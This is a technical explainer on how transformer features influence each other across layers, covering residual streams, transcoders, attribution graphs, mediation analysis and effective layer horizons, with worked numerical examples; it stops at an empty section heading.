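# Direct and chained influence between distant features in transformers

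## How one feature can reach another many layers later

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, predicts what comes next in a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer such networks, now often describe this process in terms of *features*, learned units that each respond to a recognisable property of the text, such as a Polish surname or the opening of an acronym.

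Switching off a feature in an early layer often changes another feature, or the model's output, many layers later. It is less clear whether the early feature acts on the late one directly, with its signal crossing the layers between them unchanged, or through a chain of features, each acting on another a short way ahead. Intermediate features that researchers could find, check and block may exist only if influence travels mostly through chains.

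### The residual stream

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a vector (a long list of numbers), its embedding, and every layer then updates the vector at every token position in two stages. First comes attention: a set of attention heads, running in parallel, copy information into the current position from earlier ones. Then comes the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle that works on each position separately. For layer $l$ and position $t$, the two updates are

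$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big),$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads of the layer.

The plus signs mean that each block adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The running vector at a position is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier blocks have added. Interpretability researchers call this vector the *residual stream*. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between adds its negative, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads remove information this way.

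A block reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and writes by adding its own output, also multiplied by a matrix, back to the stream. Because these steps are linear, any two layers, however far apart, have a fixed connection, which is the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. Elhage and colleagues call these connections *virtual weights* because they are not among the model's own parameters.

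However, the model normalises the stream before each read, usually by dividing the vector by the typical size of its entries. In the common version, RMSNorm, the divisor is $\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i z_i^2}$ for a vector $z$ with $d$ entries. Every entry affects $\sigma$, so each read depends a little on everything in the stream. If later layers write large vectors, an old contribution becomes proportionally smaller in the normalised vector, even though nothing has erased it from the stream.

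### Features and transcoders

Neurons, the individual entries in the middle of an MLP, are awkward units for tracing influence across layers. Many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on a mixture of unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Tracing a meaningful signal through an MLP then means following many neurons at once, each with its own nonlinearity, and how much of the signal gets through depends on the rest of the input.

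Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get round this with a *transcoder*, a wider network that they train to imitate an MLP while keeping only a few of its units active at a time. For an MLP input $x$ it computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how strongly it fires on a given input, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is the direction it writes when it does. One such feature in the small model GPT-2 responds most directly to the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it looks like a detector of mainly Polish surnames. When Dunefsky and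 colleagues went through 50 random transcoder features from a larger model, without knowing which came from the transcoder and which from a rival method, they could find a pattern in 41.

Transcoders and MLPs both have a nonlinear step, but the transcoder's is less of an obstacle to interpretation because transcoders are sparse. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) argues that a person can interpret the units on either side of the transcoder's nonlinearity, so there is no need to look inside the step any further.

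A feature in layer 3 with activation $z$ and decoder vector $d$ adds the term $z\,d$ to the sum that makes up the residual stream. A feature in layer 12 with encoder vector $e$ takes the dot product of $e$ with that stream, so the earlier feature contributes exactly $z\,(d \cdot e)$ to the later one's input, up to a normalisation factor that one can hold fixed for a given prompt. The virtual weight between the two features is $d \cdot e$, which is the same on every input, so only $z$ varies. If the MLPs in layers 4 to 11 also respond to $z\,d$, their response shows up as changes in the features of those layers, and one can count it separately.

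The case against neurons is weaker than it looked a few years ago. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, find that neurons are polysemantic over their full range of activity, but their strongest activations are about as interpretable as those of transcoder features. In late layers, over half the feature activations in the transcoders they studied come from features that closely match a single neuron. Neurons do much worse on very specific concepts. For two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired on the phrase about three times in four, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

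One of the two kinds of transcoder, the *per-layer transcoder* (PLT), replaces the MLP of a single layer, and its features write only to that layer's output. To cover a whole model, a researcher trains one PLT for every layer.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) bases its method on a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), which stands in for all the MLPs at once. Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later layer, with a separate decoder vector for each.

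### Three routes from source to target

Ameisen and colleagues study one prompt at a time. They replace the model's MLPs with transcoder features, add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and hold the normalisation factors and the attention patterns (how much each head takes from each position) at their values from the original run. These changes make the input to every feature a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, plus terms for the tokens and the corrections, so the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold for firing. Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves out any influence that works by changing them.

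A source feature can influence a target by three kinds of path. On the *residual-direct* path, the source writes its decoder vector into the stream, and the target's encoder reads it at a later layer, at the same token position. The strength of this influence is the source's activation times the virtual weight. For a CLT feature, the virtual weight adds up all the decoder vectors the source writes between its own layer and the target's, so a single "direct" connection may combine several writes. A large virtual weight does not prove influence. Millions of features share one stream of limited size, and Ameisen and colleagues find large weights between features that never fire on the same text.

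On the *attention-direct* path, one or more attention heads carry what the source wrote to where the target reads it, usually at another position. A head's attention pattern determines which positions it copies from, and its fixed output-value (OV) matrix determines what it copies and in what form. With the attention pattern held fixed, the head is a linear map, so the effect is still the source's activation times a number. That number varies from prompt to prompt because the attention pattern does.

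The remaining path is *indirect*. The source changes the activation of another feature, which changes the target, perhaps through several more features.

In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, an 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Some features that fire on the word "Analytics" help to produce this output several tokens later, mostly indirectly. Attention heads carry their signal to the last position, where it helps to activate a feature labeled "say _A" because it promotes outputs with an A in the second place. The groups "say DA_" and "say DAG" also lie between "Analytics" and the output, and all of these are in layer 13 or later.

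Attention heads also copy the signal from the "Analytics" features to the last position in a form that the output layer can read without further MLP features. This is the attention-direct path. A residual-direct path from "Analytics" to "DAG" cannot exist, because only attention heads move information between positions. But the chain does contain residual-direct steps. The "say DAG" features fire at the position where the model makes its prediction, so what they write can go straight through the residual stream to the output. An indirect path is therefore a series of direct steps, and in the chain from "Analytics" only the first requires attention.

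### Direct, mediated and total effect

The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for identifying the paths through which a cause produces its result. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug's *total effect* is the whole difference it makes to the disease, including through the aspirin. Its *direct effect* is the difference it would make if patients took only as much aspirin as they would have without the drug. Its *indirect* or *mediated effect* is the difference the extra aspirin would make without the drug.

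In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how much of an input's effect on a language model's output passes through particular neurons and attention heads. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13. That change is the total effect. To find the part that passes through a given neuron, they kept "nurse" in the text and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". To find the direct part, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". Experimenters can test the same network under both conditions, whereas they can't both treat and not treat the same patient.

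Suppose a source feature S has activation 2 and connects to a target feature T with weight 0.3. S also connects to an intermediate feature M with weight 0.5, and M connects to T with weight 0.8. If we switch S off while holding M's activation fixed, the input to T falls by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is the direct effect. If M can change too, its activation falls by 2 × 0.5 = 1, which lowers the input to T by another 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, the mediated effect. The total effect is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

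The effects add up to the total only because everything in the example is linear. If M's activation had started at 0.4, it could not have fallen below zero, so switching S off would have removed only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 through M, and the total would have been 0.92. Pearl gives a more extreme case, in which a patient takes aspirin only when treated and the treatment works only together with aspirin. The treatment has no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, but it does have one if aspirin is held at some other level. In a nonlinear system, the size of a direct effect depends on the values at which the intermediate variables are held. Vig and colleagues were therefore surprised to find that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total in their data.

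Whether an effect is "direct" also depends on which variables the analyst includes. In the invented example, an analyst who had never heard of M and recorded only S and T would correctly call the whole 1.4 direct. Published definitions differ in the same way. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats attention outputs as variables. By its definition, only a unit at the final token position can have a direct effect on the prediction made there, because anything from elsewhere must pass through a head. The shortcut from "Analytics" to "DAG" is therefore indirect by this definition but direct by that of Ameisen and colleagues, whose graphs have no nodes for heads. The two groups do not disagree about any fact. "Direct" means only that no node of the chosen graph lies between source and target, and the signal may still have passed through any number of components that the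 graph omits.

### Passing through layers and passing through features

In one sense, all influence in a transformer is trivially mediated, because each layer computes its output only from the state just before it. For example, layers 1 to 9 can affect the model's output only through the vectors at all token positions between layers 9 and 10. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes the search for sets of neurons that completely mediate an effect as a central aim of this kind of research. The full residual state at any layer meets that criterion automatically, for every effect and every prompt, so showing that it does is uninformative.

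The dispute is over whether the signal has to change other features on its way. Suppose a feature in layer 3 writes a vector that no feature in layers 4 to 11 responds to, and a feature in layer 12 then reads it. The effect is direct, even though the vector was present in the residual stream at all eight layers in between. If a feature in layer 6 had read the vector and written a new one, and the layer 12 feature had read that new vector instead, the effect would have been mediated, although it crossed the same layers.

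*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that adding a vector at one layer changes what every later block contributes. Those blocks receive a different input, and their response to it is nonlinear. Even a vector that no feature is tuned to will shift the normalisation factor slightly. Some mediated effect is therefore nearly always present, and the dispute is about how much of the total effect runs through chains of intermediate features.

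There are three main views of how a feature influences another many layers later. The first is that features mostly act on others a few layers ahead, and distant effects build up through chains of these short steps. The second is that features often act directly on targets many layers away, with only the residual stream and attention heads in between. The third is that the question has no answer until we define what counts as a feature, because the same computation can appear as one long connection in one graph and as a chain of short ones in another.

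## How attribution graphs add up chains of effects

Attribution graphs measure how much of an effect travels by each route, which we need to know to choose between these views. For a single prompt, an attribution graph records the direct effect of every active feature on every later one. A chain of effects is a path through the graph, and its strength is the product of the direct effects along it.

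### Nodes and edges

The graphs of Ameisen and colleagues contain four kinds of node. Each token in the prompt has a node for its embedding, and each feature has a node at every position where it is active. Output nodes represent the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) of the most likely next tokens. Each error node represents the correction term of one MLP at one position. Edges run from tokens, features and errors to features and outputs. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains how the errors arose.

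The weight of an edge is the amount that the source $s$ adds to the input of the target $t$:

$$E_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(\text{dec}_s^{\,\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell}\;\text{enc}_t$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $\text{dec}_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $\text{enc}_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ maps a vector in the residual stream at the source's position, just after layer $\ell$, to the residual stream at the target's position, where the target reads it. The sum runs over the layers at which the source writes before the target reads. A PLT feature writes at only one layer, so its sum has one term. For a token, the embedding replaces the activation and decoder vector.

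$J_\ell$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. An ordinary Jacobian would include every effect of what the source wrote, including the responses of the MLPs in between. Ameisen and colleagues prevent this with *stop-gradients*, which treat chosen quantities as constants when computing derivatives. They apply stop-gradients to the attention patterns and normalisation factors, which they have frozen anyway, and to the MLP outputs. They block the MLP outputs because the graph already shows the MLPs' responses as effects on other features, and including those responses in the source's own edge to the target would count them twice.

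With the MLPs blocked, a signal has only two options at each layer. It can stay in the residual stream unchanged, or it can pass through an attention head, which multiplies it by an attention weight $\alpha$ and by the head's OV matrix. $J_\ell$ is the sum over every possible sequence of such steps:

$$J_\ell = \sum_{p}\,\prod_{i} \pi_i, \qquad \pi_i = I \ \text{ or }\ \alpha_i\,\text{OV}_{h_i},$$

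where $p$ runs over all the paths between the two points and $\pi_i$ is the $i$-th step of a path.

There are many of these paths, even between two features at the same position. Attention never moves information backward in the text, so a path that starts and ends at the same position has to stay there. At each layer, it can either go through one of the heads, since a head can copy from its own position, or skip them all. With 12 heads per layer, that gives 13 options at each layer and about 138 billion paths across ten layers. One backward pass from the target adds up all the paths without listing them and gives the edges from all of the target's sources at once.

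A single edge therefore combines the residual-direct and attention-direct routes, however many heads the signal passed through on the way.

In this notation, the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s \to t}.$$

If a feature receives 5 from one source, 3 from another and 2 from an error node, its input is 10, and the first source accounts for half of it.

### From single edges to chains

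On a short prompt, a graph can have millions of edges, far too many for anyone to trace chains by hand. Ameisen and colleagues instead convert the edges into shares and let matrix algebra do the adding. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of all the edges that enter the same node:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|E_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |E_{s' \to t}|}.$$

The division is necessary because an edge gives the whole contribution of its source feature. Suppose a feature $f_1$ feeds a feature $f_2$, which feeds the output. To find how much of the edge from $f_2$ to the output traces back to $f_1$, one has to know what fraction of $f_2$'s input came from $f_1$.

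Each entry of $A$ is the strength of a path with one edge. The matrix $A^2$ gives the total strength of all paths with two edges, because its entry for a source and target multiplies the two shares along each path and adds up the results over every possible intermediate node. $A^3$ does the same for paths with three edges, and so on. The *influence matrix* adds them all together:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

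This series cannot grow without limit because only finitely many of its terms are nonzero. Every edge leads to a later layer, so no path can return to a node it has already visited. The 18-layer research model of Ameisen and colleagues has no MLP in its first layer, which leaves 17 layers of features. The longest possible path goes from a token through one feature in each of those layers to the output. This path has 18 edges, so $A^{19}$ and all higher powers are zero.

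The closed form follows from this. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a similar matrix that links tokens in a vision-language model. The proof multiplies $I - A$ by the series $I + A + A^2 + \cdots + A^{n-1}$. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving $I - A^n$, which equals $I$ once $n$ exceeds the length of the longest path. The series is therefore the inverse of $I - A$, and subtracting $I$ from it removes the "paths" with no edges.

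A node's influence on the output is the probability that a random walk passes through it. The walk starts at the output and steps back from each node to one of its sources, chosen with a probability equal to that source's share. It ends at a token or an error node, since these have no sources.

### A worked example

An example graph has one token $e$, an early feature $f_1$, a late feature $f_2$ and one output. Each row of the table gives the share of one node's input that comes from each node.

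| Target | From $e$ | From $f_1$ | From $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1.0 | – | – |
| $f_2$ | 0.1 | 0.9 | – |
| Output | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Four paths lead from the token to the output. The direct edge carries 0.2. The path through $f_1$ alone carries 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.3, and the path through $f_2$ alone carries 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The path through both features carries 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.45. Paths of length 1, 2 and 3 therefore carry a total of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, respectively. The mean path length, weighted by these totals, is 0.2 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 = 2.25.

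The influence of $f_1$ on the output is 0.3 directly plus 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 through $f_2$, or 0.75 in all, so 60% of its influence is mediated. When chains are counted, $f_1$ matters more than $f_2$, even though its direct edge to the output is weaker (0.3, compared with 0.5 for $f_2$).

Ameisen and colleagues measure path lengths in real graphs in the same way. For each length $k$, they use $A^k$ to calculate how much tokens influence the output through paths of $k$ edges, then divide by the tokens' total influence on the output through paths of any length. By this measure, graphs built from CLTs have shorter paths than graphs built from PLTs.

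The length of a path is the number of edges in it, and each edge can span any number of layers. But a path from a token to the output has to cover the whole depth of the model, so if it has few edges, some of them must span many layers. In an 18-layer model, the edges of a two-edge path span nine layers on average. A short mean path length therefore looks like evidence that features directly influence features many layers later.

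The evidence from cross-layer features is weaker than it looks. An edge from a CLT feature in layer 2 to a feature in layer 16 spans 14 layers, but part of its weight may come from what the first feature writes in layer 15. The mean also doesn't show where the long edges are. In the worked example, it would be 2.25 whether $f_1$ and $f_2$ were in neighbouring layers or thirty layers apart.

### Pruning

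Even a graph of modest size is too big to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two stages. First they rank the nodes by their influence on the output, weighting the output nodes by their probabilities if there are several. They keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. Then they score each remaining edge by its share times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the top edges that together account for about 98% of the total. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500.

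Ameisen and colleagues picked these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Other groups use slightly different ones. For example, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) keeps 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence.

Pruning can make a mediated effect look direct. In the worked example, the influences of $e$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 2.25. The published procedure keeps nodes while their running total is at most 80% of the sum. Together, $e$ and $f_1$ account for 78%, and adding $f_2$ would bring the total to 100%, so the procedure removes $f_2$. In the pruned graph, $f_1$ acts on the output only through its direct edge, although most of its influence passed through $f_2$.

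In a graph with thousands of nodes, one feature as important as $f_2$ would survive pruning. But an effect can pass through hundreds of features that are each weak enough to be pruned. So a pruned graph that shows only a direct edge is poor evidence that the effect is direct, unless someone has checked the full graph.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from nodes that a researcher can interpret. The *replacement score* is the fraction of the total influence on the output that comes from tokens rather than error nodes. It equals the probability that the random walk ends at a token.

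The *completeness score* is more lenient than the replacement score. It is a weighted average, over all nodes with inputs, of the share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features rather than errors. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight. An error far back in a long chain makes the whole chain count against the replacement score, but it lowers the completeness score only at the node where it enters.

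Suppose that $f_1$ in the worked example takes 0.6 of its input from $e$ and 0.4 from an error node. The token's influence on the output then falls from 1.0 to 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.70, which is the replacement score. The completeness score is a weighted average of the fraction of each node's input that is explained. This fraction is 1 for the output (weight 1.0) and $f_2$ (weight 0.5), and 0.6 for $f_1$ (weight 0.75), so the score is 1.95 / 2.25, or about 0.87.

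The error node also lowers the mean length of the paths that still reach the token from 2.25 to 2.1, although the features act on one another just as before. Longer paths pass through more features, so they tend to lose more weight to errors. If every feature took a fifth of its input from error nodes, a path through one feature would keep 80% of its weight and a path through five would keep 33%. Measured path lengths are therefore biased downward wherever transcoders make large errors.

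Pruning lowers both the replacement score and the completeness score. A joint review of attribution graphs by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations describes how to recompute the replacement score after pruning. When a node is removed, its output is added to the error node at the same layer and position, so what it explained now counts as unexplained. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report that the graph had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87 with a node threshold of 95%. At 80% it had 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and at 70% it had 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

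A replacement model can get better at imitating the original model's outputs while its replacement score falls. In the joint review, researchers fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 so that a model running on them would predict the next token more like the original does. The gap between the two models' predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Neither measure establishes whether the features work by the same steps as the original model.

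### Cancelling paths and missing nodes

Taking absolute values makes the shares easy to add up, but it removes the distinction between excitation and inhibition. Suppose an output receives +4 from feature $a$, −4 from feature $b$ and +2 from token $y$, and that $a$ and $b$ both get all their input from another token, $x$. The shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so $x$ has an influence of 0.8 and $y$ only 0.2. But removing $x$ would leave the output unchanged, because the +4 and −4 cancel, while removing $y$ would lower it by 2.

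Ameisen and colleagues mention that one can set negative edges to zero instead. That doesn't help here because it would remove $b$ from the calculation and still give $x$ two-thirds of the influence.

Real features receive large inputs of opposite sign. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes a feature in GPT-2 that fires on text inside square brackets. An opening-bracket feature excites it and a closing-bracket feature inhibits it. At a token after a closed inner pair but still inside the outer pair, the opening-bracket feature contributes 314% of the in-bracket feature's activation, so other inputs must cancel about two-thirds of that contribution. Shares based on absolute values cannot exceed 100%, and they would make this look like an ordinary majority contribution.

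A source's share of a feature's input can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing that source. For example, if a feature fires only when its input exceeds 9 and its input is 10, removing a source that supplied 2 stops the feature from firing, even though that source's share was only 20%.

An attribution graph has no node for a feature that does not fire on the prompt, even if other features are suppressing it. Lindsey and colleagues' joint review lists finding important suppressive edges as an open problem, because a graph explains why a model behaved as it did but not why it didn't behave another way.

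*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives an example. The researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. A group of "gate" features promotes the model's default answer, which is no. When the model does detect the injection, features in earlier layers have suppressed the gates. Resetting fewer than 200 gate features to their normal values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. An attribution graph of a successful detection would omit any gate that other features had completely suppressed, along with the chain that suppressed it.

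Chains that lead back to an error node end there, so a researcher can't tell whether they would have continued through more features or gone straight to a token. Lindsey and colleagues report in their joint review that in many cases errors are so common that they block the tracing of important circuits.

### Other ways to score paths

Some of these problems come from the score that Ameisen and colleagues chose, and other scores avoid them but have other drawbacks. Ameisen and colleagues calculate edges essentially as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda did, but extend the method to features that write at several layers. They also added error nodes and a pruning rule based on the whole graph.

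*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also from 2024, keeps the signs. It scores a node by multiplying its activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. The derivative sums the effects along all paths from the node to the output through active features, so opposing paths cancel. In the example above, $x$ would score 4 − 4 = 0 and $y$ would score 2. The scores of all nodes without inputs add up exactly to the output.

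Signed scores come closer to the effect of removing the node. But pruning the graph by them would discard $x$, even though $x$ drives the output's two largest inputs.

The same work introduced *hierarchical attribution*, a pruning method that removes weak nodes during the backward pass instead of afterwards, so the scores of earlier nodes count only the remaining paths. On 20 prompts in which GPT-2 had to predict who received an object, the method recovered more of the output than ordinary pruning with the same number of nodes.

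*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measures mediation more directly. Instead of dividing up the activity in one run of the model, it explains the change between two runs, one with an injected vector and one without. Let $s$ be the strength of the injection, $L$ the output of interest, $u$ an earlier feature and $v$ a later one. The weight of the edge between them is

$$\frac{1}{\Delta L}\int_0^{s} \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\,\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial z_u}\,\frac{\partial z_u}{\partial s}\,ds,$$

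where $\Delta L$ is the total change in the output. The three derivatives measure how much the injection changes $u$, how much $u$ changes $v$, and how much $v$ changes the output. The edge is strong only if all three are large somewhere along the way. Because the integral follows the injection from zero to full strength, it can include a gate feature that is active at first and silent at the end. It also keeps signs, and its derivatives pass through the attention patterns that Ameisen and colleagues freeze.

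For the scores to add up to the total effect, the features must form a *complete cut*, a set of variables that all influence has to pass through and in which no variable depends on another. The full residual stream at one layer, decomposed into features and an error term, is a complete cut. If a graph included one at every layer, a vector that passed through ten layers unchanged would appear as a chain of ten steps. The published graphs partly avoid this by showing residual-stream features only at the layer of the injection, and features of MLP and attention outputs after that.

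Another option is to give longer paths less weight. Yuan and colleagues multiply each path by a factor $\gamma$ for every edge it contains, an idea they take from a 1953 method for ranking people's status in social networks. The sum becomes

$$\gamma A + \gamma^2 A^2 + \gamma^3 A^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma A)^{-1} - I.$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.5, the weights of paths of length 1, 2 and 3 in the worked example become 0.1, 0.0875 and 0.056, and the mean length drops from 2.25 to about 1.8. A discount might make sense if each extra edge added to the error in a path's estimated strength, but it also biases the measurement toward short paths.

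Yuan and colleagues tested the discount by removing or restoring the highest-scoring parts of the input and measuring how the probability of the model's response changed. Their method worked best with no discount ($\gamma$ = 1), while an older method for scoring the direct edges worked best with $\gamma$ around 0.5. This suggests that the best discount depends more on flaws in the edge scores than on how the model works.

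Their results also show how much a measure limited to direct edges can miss. In one analysis, the image's share of the influence on the model's answer was 0.7% with direct edges alone, 6.2% with paths of up to eight edges, and 8.5% with all paths. But the nodes in these graphs are tokens, so the chains run through text the model has written, not through features in successive layers.

### Available tools

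Ameisen and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, and researchers elsewhere can now build attribution graphs with public software. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released a library called circuit-tracer, and the research group EleutherAI released another called Attribute. The website Neuronpedia lets users make graphs in a browser, and they had made more than 7,000 by the time of the joint review.

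According to its PyPI page, version 0.5.0 of *circuit-tracer* supports PLTs for several families of open models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. It supports CLTs for only three models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B. By default, the software includes up to ten of the most likely next tokens, stopping sooner if they cover 95% of the probability. It limits the graph to 7,500 features and then prunes it with the same 80% and 98% thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues. Users can also set features to new values and see how the output changes, which is the usual way to check whether a chain in the graph exists in the model.

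## The view that influence travels in short steps

The first of the three views is that distant effects build up through chains of short steps. It does not specify how short a step has to be. Some of the evidence for it concerns neighbouring layers, and some concerns distances of up to half the model.

### Early contributions fade

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream's norm (its length as a vector) tends to grow. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, the norm grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Blocks normalise the stream before using it, so as the norm grows, earlier contributions become a smaller part of each block's input.

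Suppose an early layer writes a vector of norm 5 into a stream of norm 100. If the stream then grows by 5% per layer, the vector's relative size after $n$ layers is

$$\frac{5}{100 \times 1.05^{n}}.$$

This starts at 5% and falls to about 1.2% after 30 layers, by which time the stream has a norm of 432.

A feature reads only one direction in the stream, so the vector has to stand out from whatever else lies along that direction. GPT-2 XL's stream has 1,600 dimensions. If the rest of the stream pointed in a random direction, its typical component along any given direction would be its norm divided by 40, the square root of 1,600. That component would be 2.5 at first, compared with our vector's norm of 5, and about 11 thirty layers later.

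A late layer could therefore read the information more reliably if an intermediate feature had picked it up while it was still strong and written it again at the new, larger scale. The intermediate feature would then mediate the early feature's effect on the late one.

One proposed explanation for the growth is that models use it to get rid of old information. A block can't easily delete a vector by writing its negative, because the block reads only the normalised stream, which doesn't show how large the negative should be. It is easier to make every new vector a few percent larger, so that the old ones make up a smaller share of the stream. This is a conjecture, but the growth seems to come at least partly from the model's weights. When the MLPs of GPT-2 XL are given random input vectors of a fixed size, their outputs still grow at about the same rate from layer 30 to layer 43.

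Newer models have the same problem. The Kimi Team (2026), a research group at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the norm's growth in standard language models as "uncontrolled" and says it progressively dilutes each layer's contribution. But in some GPT-Neo and Pythia models, the norm falls in later layers.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model from Meta. Its residual stream grows rapidly, while the layers' contributions grow more slowly. Relative to the stream, a layer's contribution stays roughly constant through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle and recovers only in the last few layers. A layer can't enlarge the stream by a greater fraction than it writes, so through most of the second half, what earlier layers wrote shrinks only slowly relative to the stream.

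Csordás and colleagues also compared the direction of each layer's contribution with the direction of the residual stream. Some early layers reinforce the existing content, but most layers in the first half tend to write against it, which suggests erasure. Around the middle this reverses, and later layers mainly strengthen what is already there. Erasure is better evidence for chains than fading is, because information that an early layer has deleted can reach a late layer only if some other component has copied it first. The comparison is crude, though, because it gives one number for a layer's whole output and so can't identify which features the layer erases.

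Growth in the residual stream makes early contributions harder for later layers to read, but this fading alone is too slow to confine influence to a few layers. At 5% growth per layer, a contribution keeps over 60% of its relative size after ten layers and takes about 14 to lose half. A late feature can also compensate with a larger encoder vector, and the layers in between can keep a direction clear by writing to others.

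### How far back a layer needs to read

The AI researcher Alex Turner proposed a way to measure how far back the useful information lies. Suppose each layer can read only what the preceding $k$ layers wrote, so that the input to layer $n$ is

$$\sum_{i=n-k}^{n-1}\left(\text{attn}^{(i)} + \text{MLP}^{(i)}\right)$$

instead of the full residual stream. The *effective layer horizon* is the smallest $k$ for which the model's outputs or capabilities are "qualitatively unchanged". A model with a horizon of 1 would contain only computations that pass through every layer. If some important computation ran straight from the tokens to the last layer, the horizon would have to equal the full depth of the model. A short horizon would therefore count against the idea that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallow paths.

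Joseph Miller tried this on two models. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, seemed too small to have a horizon. In GPT-2 XL, the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) fell smoothly as the horizon grew, from nearly 9 towards its normal value of 3.14, with the steepest fall between horizons of 10 and 25. Guessing uniformly among all of GPT-2's tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the model was close to useless at the shortest horizons.

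This result suggests that the most distant layers matter less, but also that steps are often not very short. If signals moved only two or three layers at a time, a horizon of ten layers would do little harm. Much of the information GPT-2 XL uses seems to come from more than ten layers back.

The flat end of the curve is partly an artefact. A horizon of 25 changes nothing for the first 25 layers, because they have at most 25 layers to read from. In a 48-layer model, a horizon of 25 cuts only 253 of the 1,128 connections between an earlier and a later layer (22%), whereas a horizon of 10 cuts 703 (62%). The loss may be nearly normal at long horizons simply because the test cuts so few connections. One remedy is to impose the limit only on layers after the twentieth when testing horizons of up to 20, but then the test can't measure the horizons of earlier layers.

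The loss falls faster between horizons of 10 and 25 layers than between 1 and 10, even though each extra layer restores fewer connections on average (30 rather than 42). Reads of 10 to 25 layers may be especially useful to the model, or the model may be so damaged at short horizons that restoring a few more connections can't help much.

Other flaws in the test exaggerate how far back layers need to read. The sum in the definition leaves out the token embeddings, so a late layer loses the identity of the current token unless a recent layer has rewritten it. Removing distant contributions also changes the average content and size of the stream, so later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. The loss can therefore rise even if the removed contributions held no information about the particular text. A fairer test would replace each distant contribution with its average value.

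### Where neurons get their input

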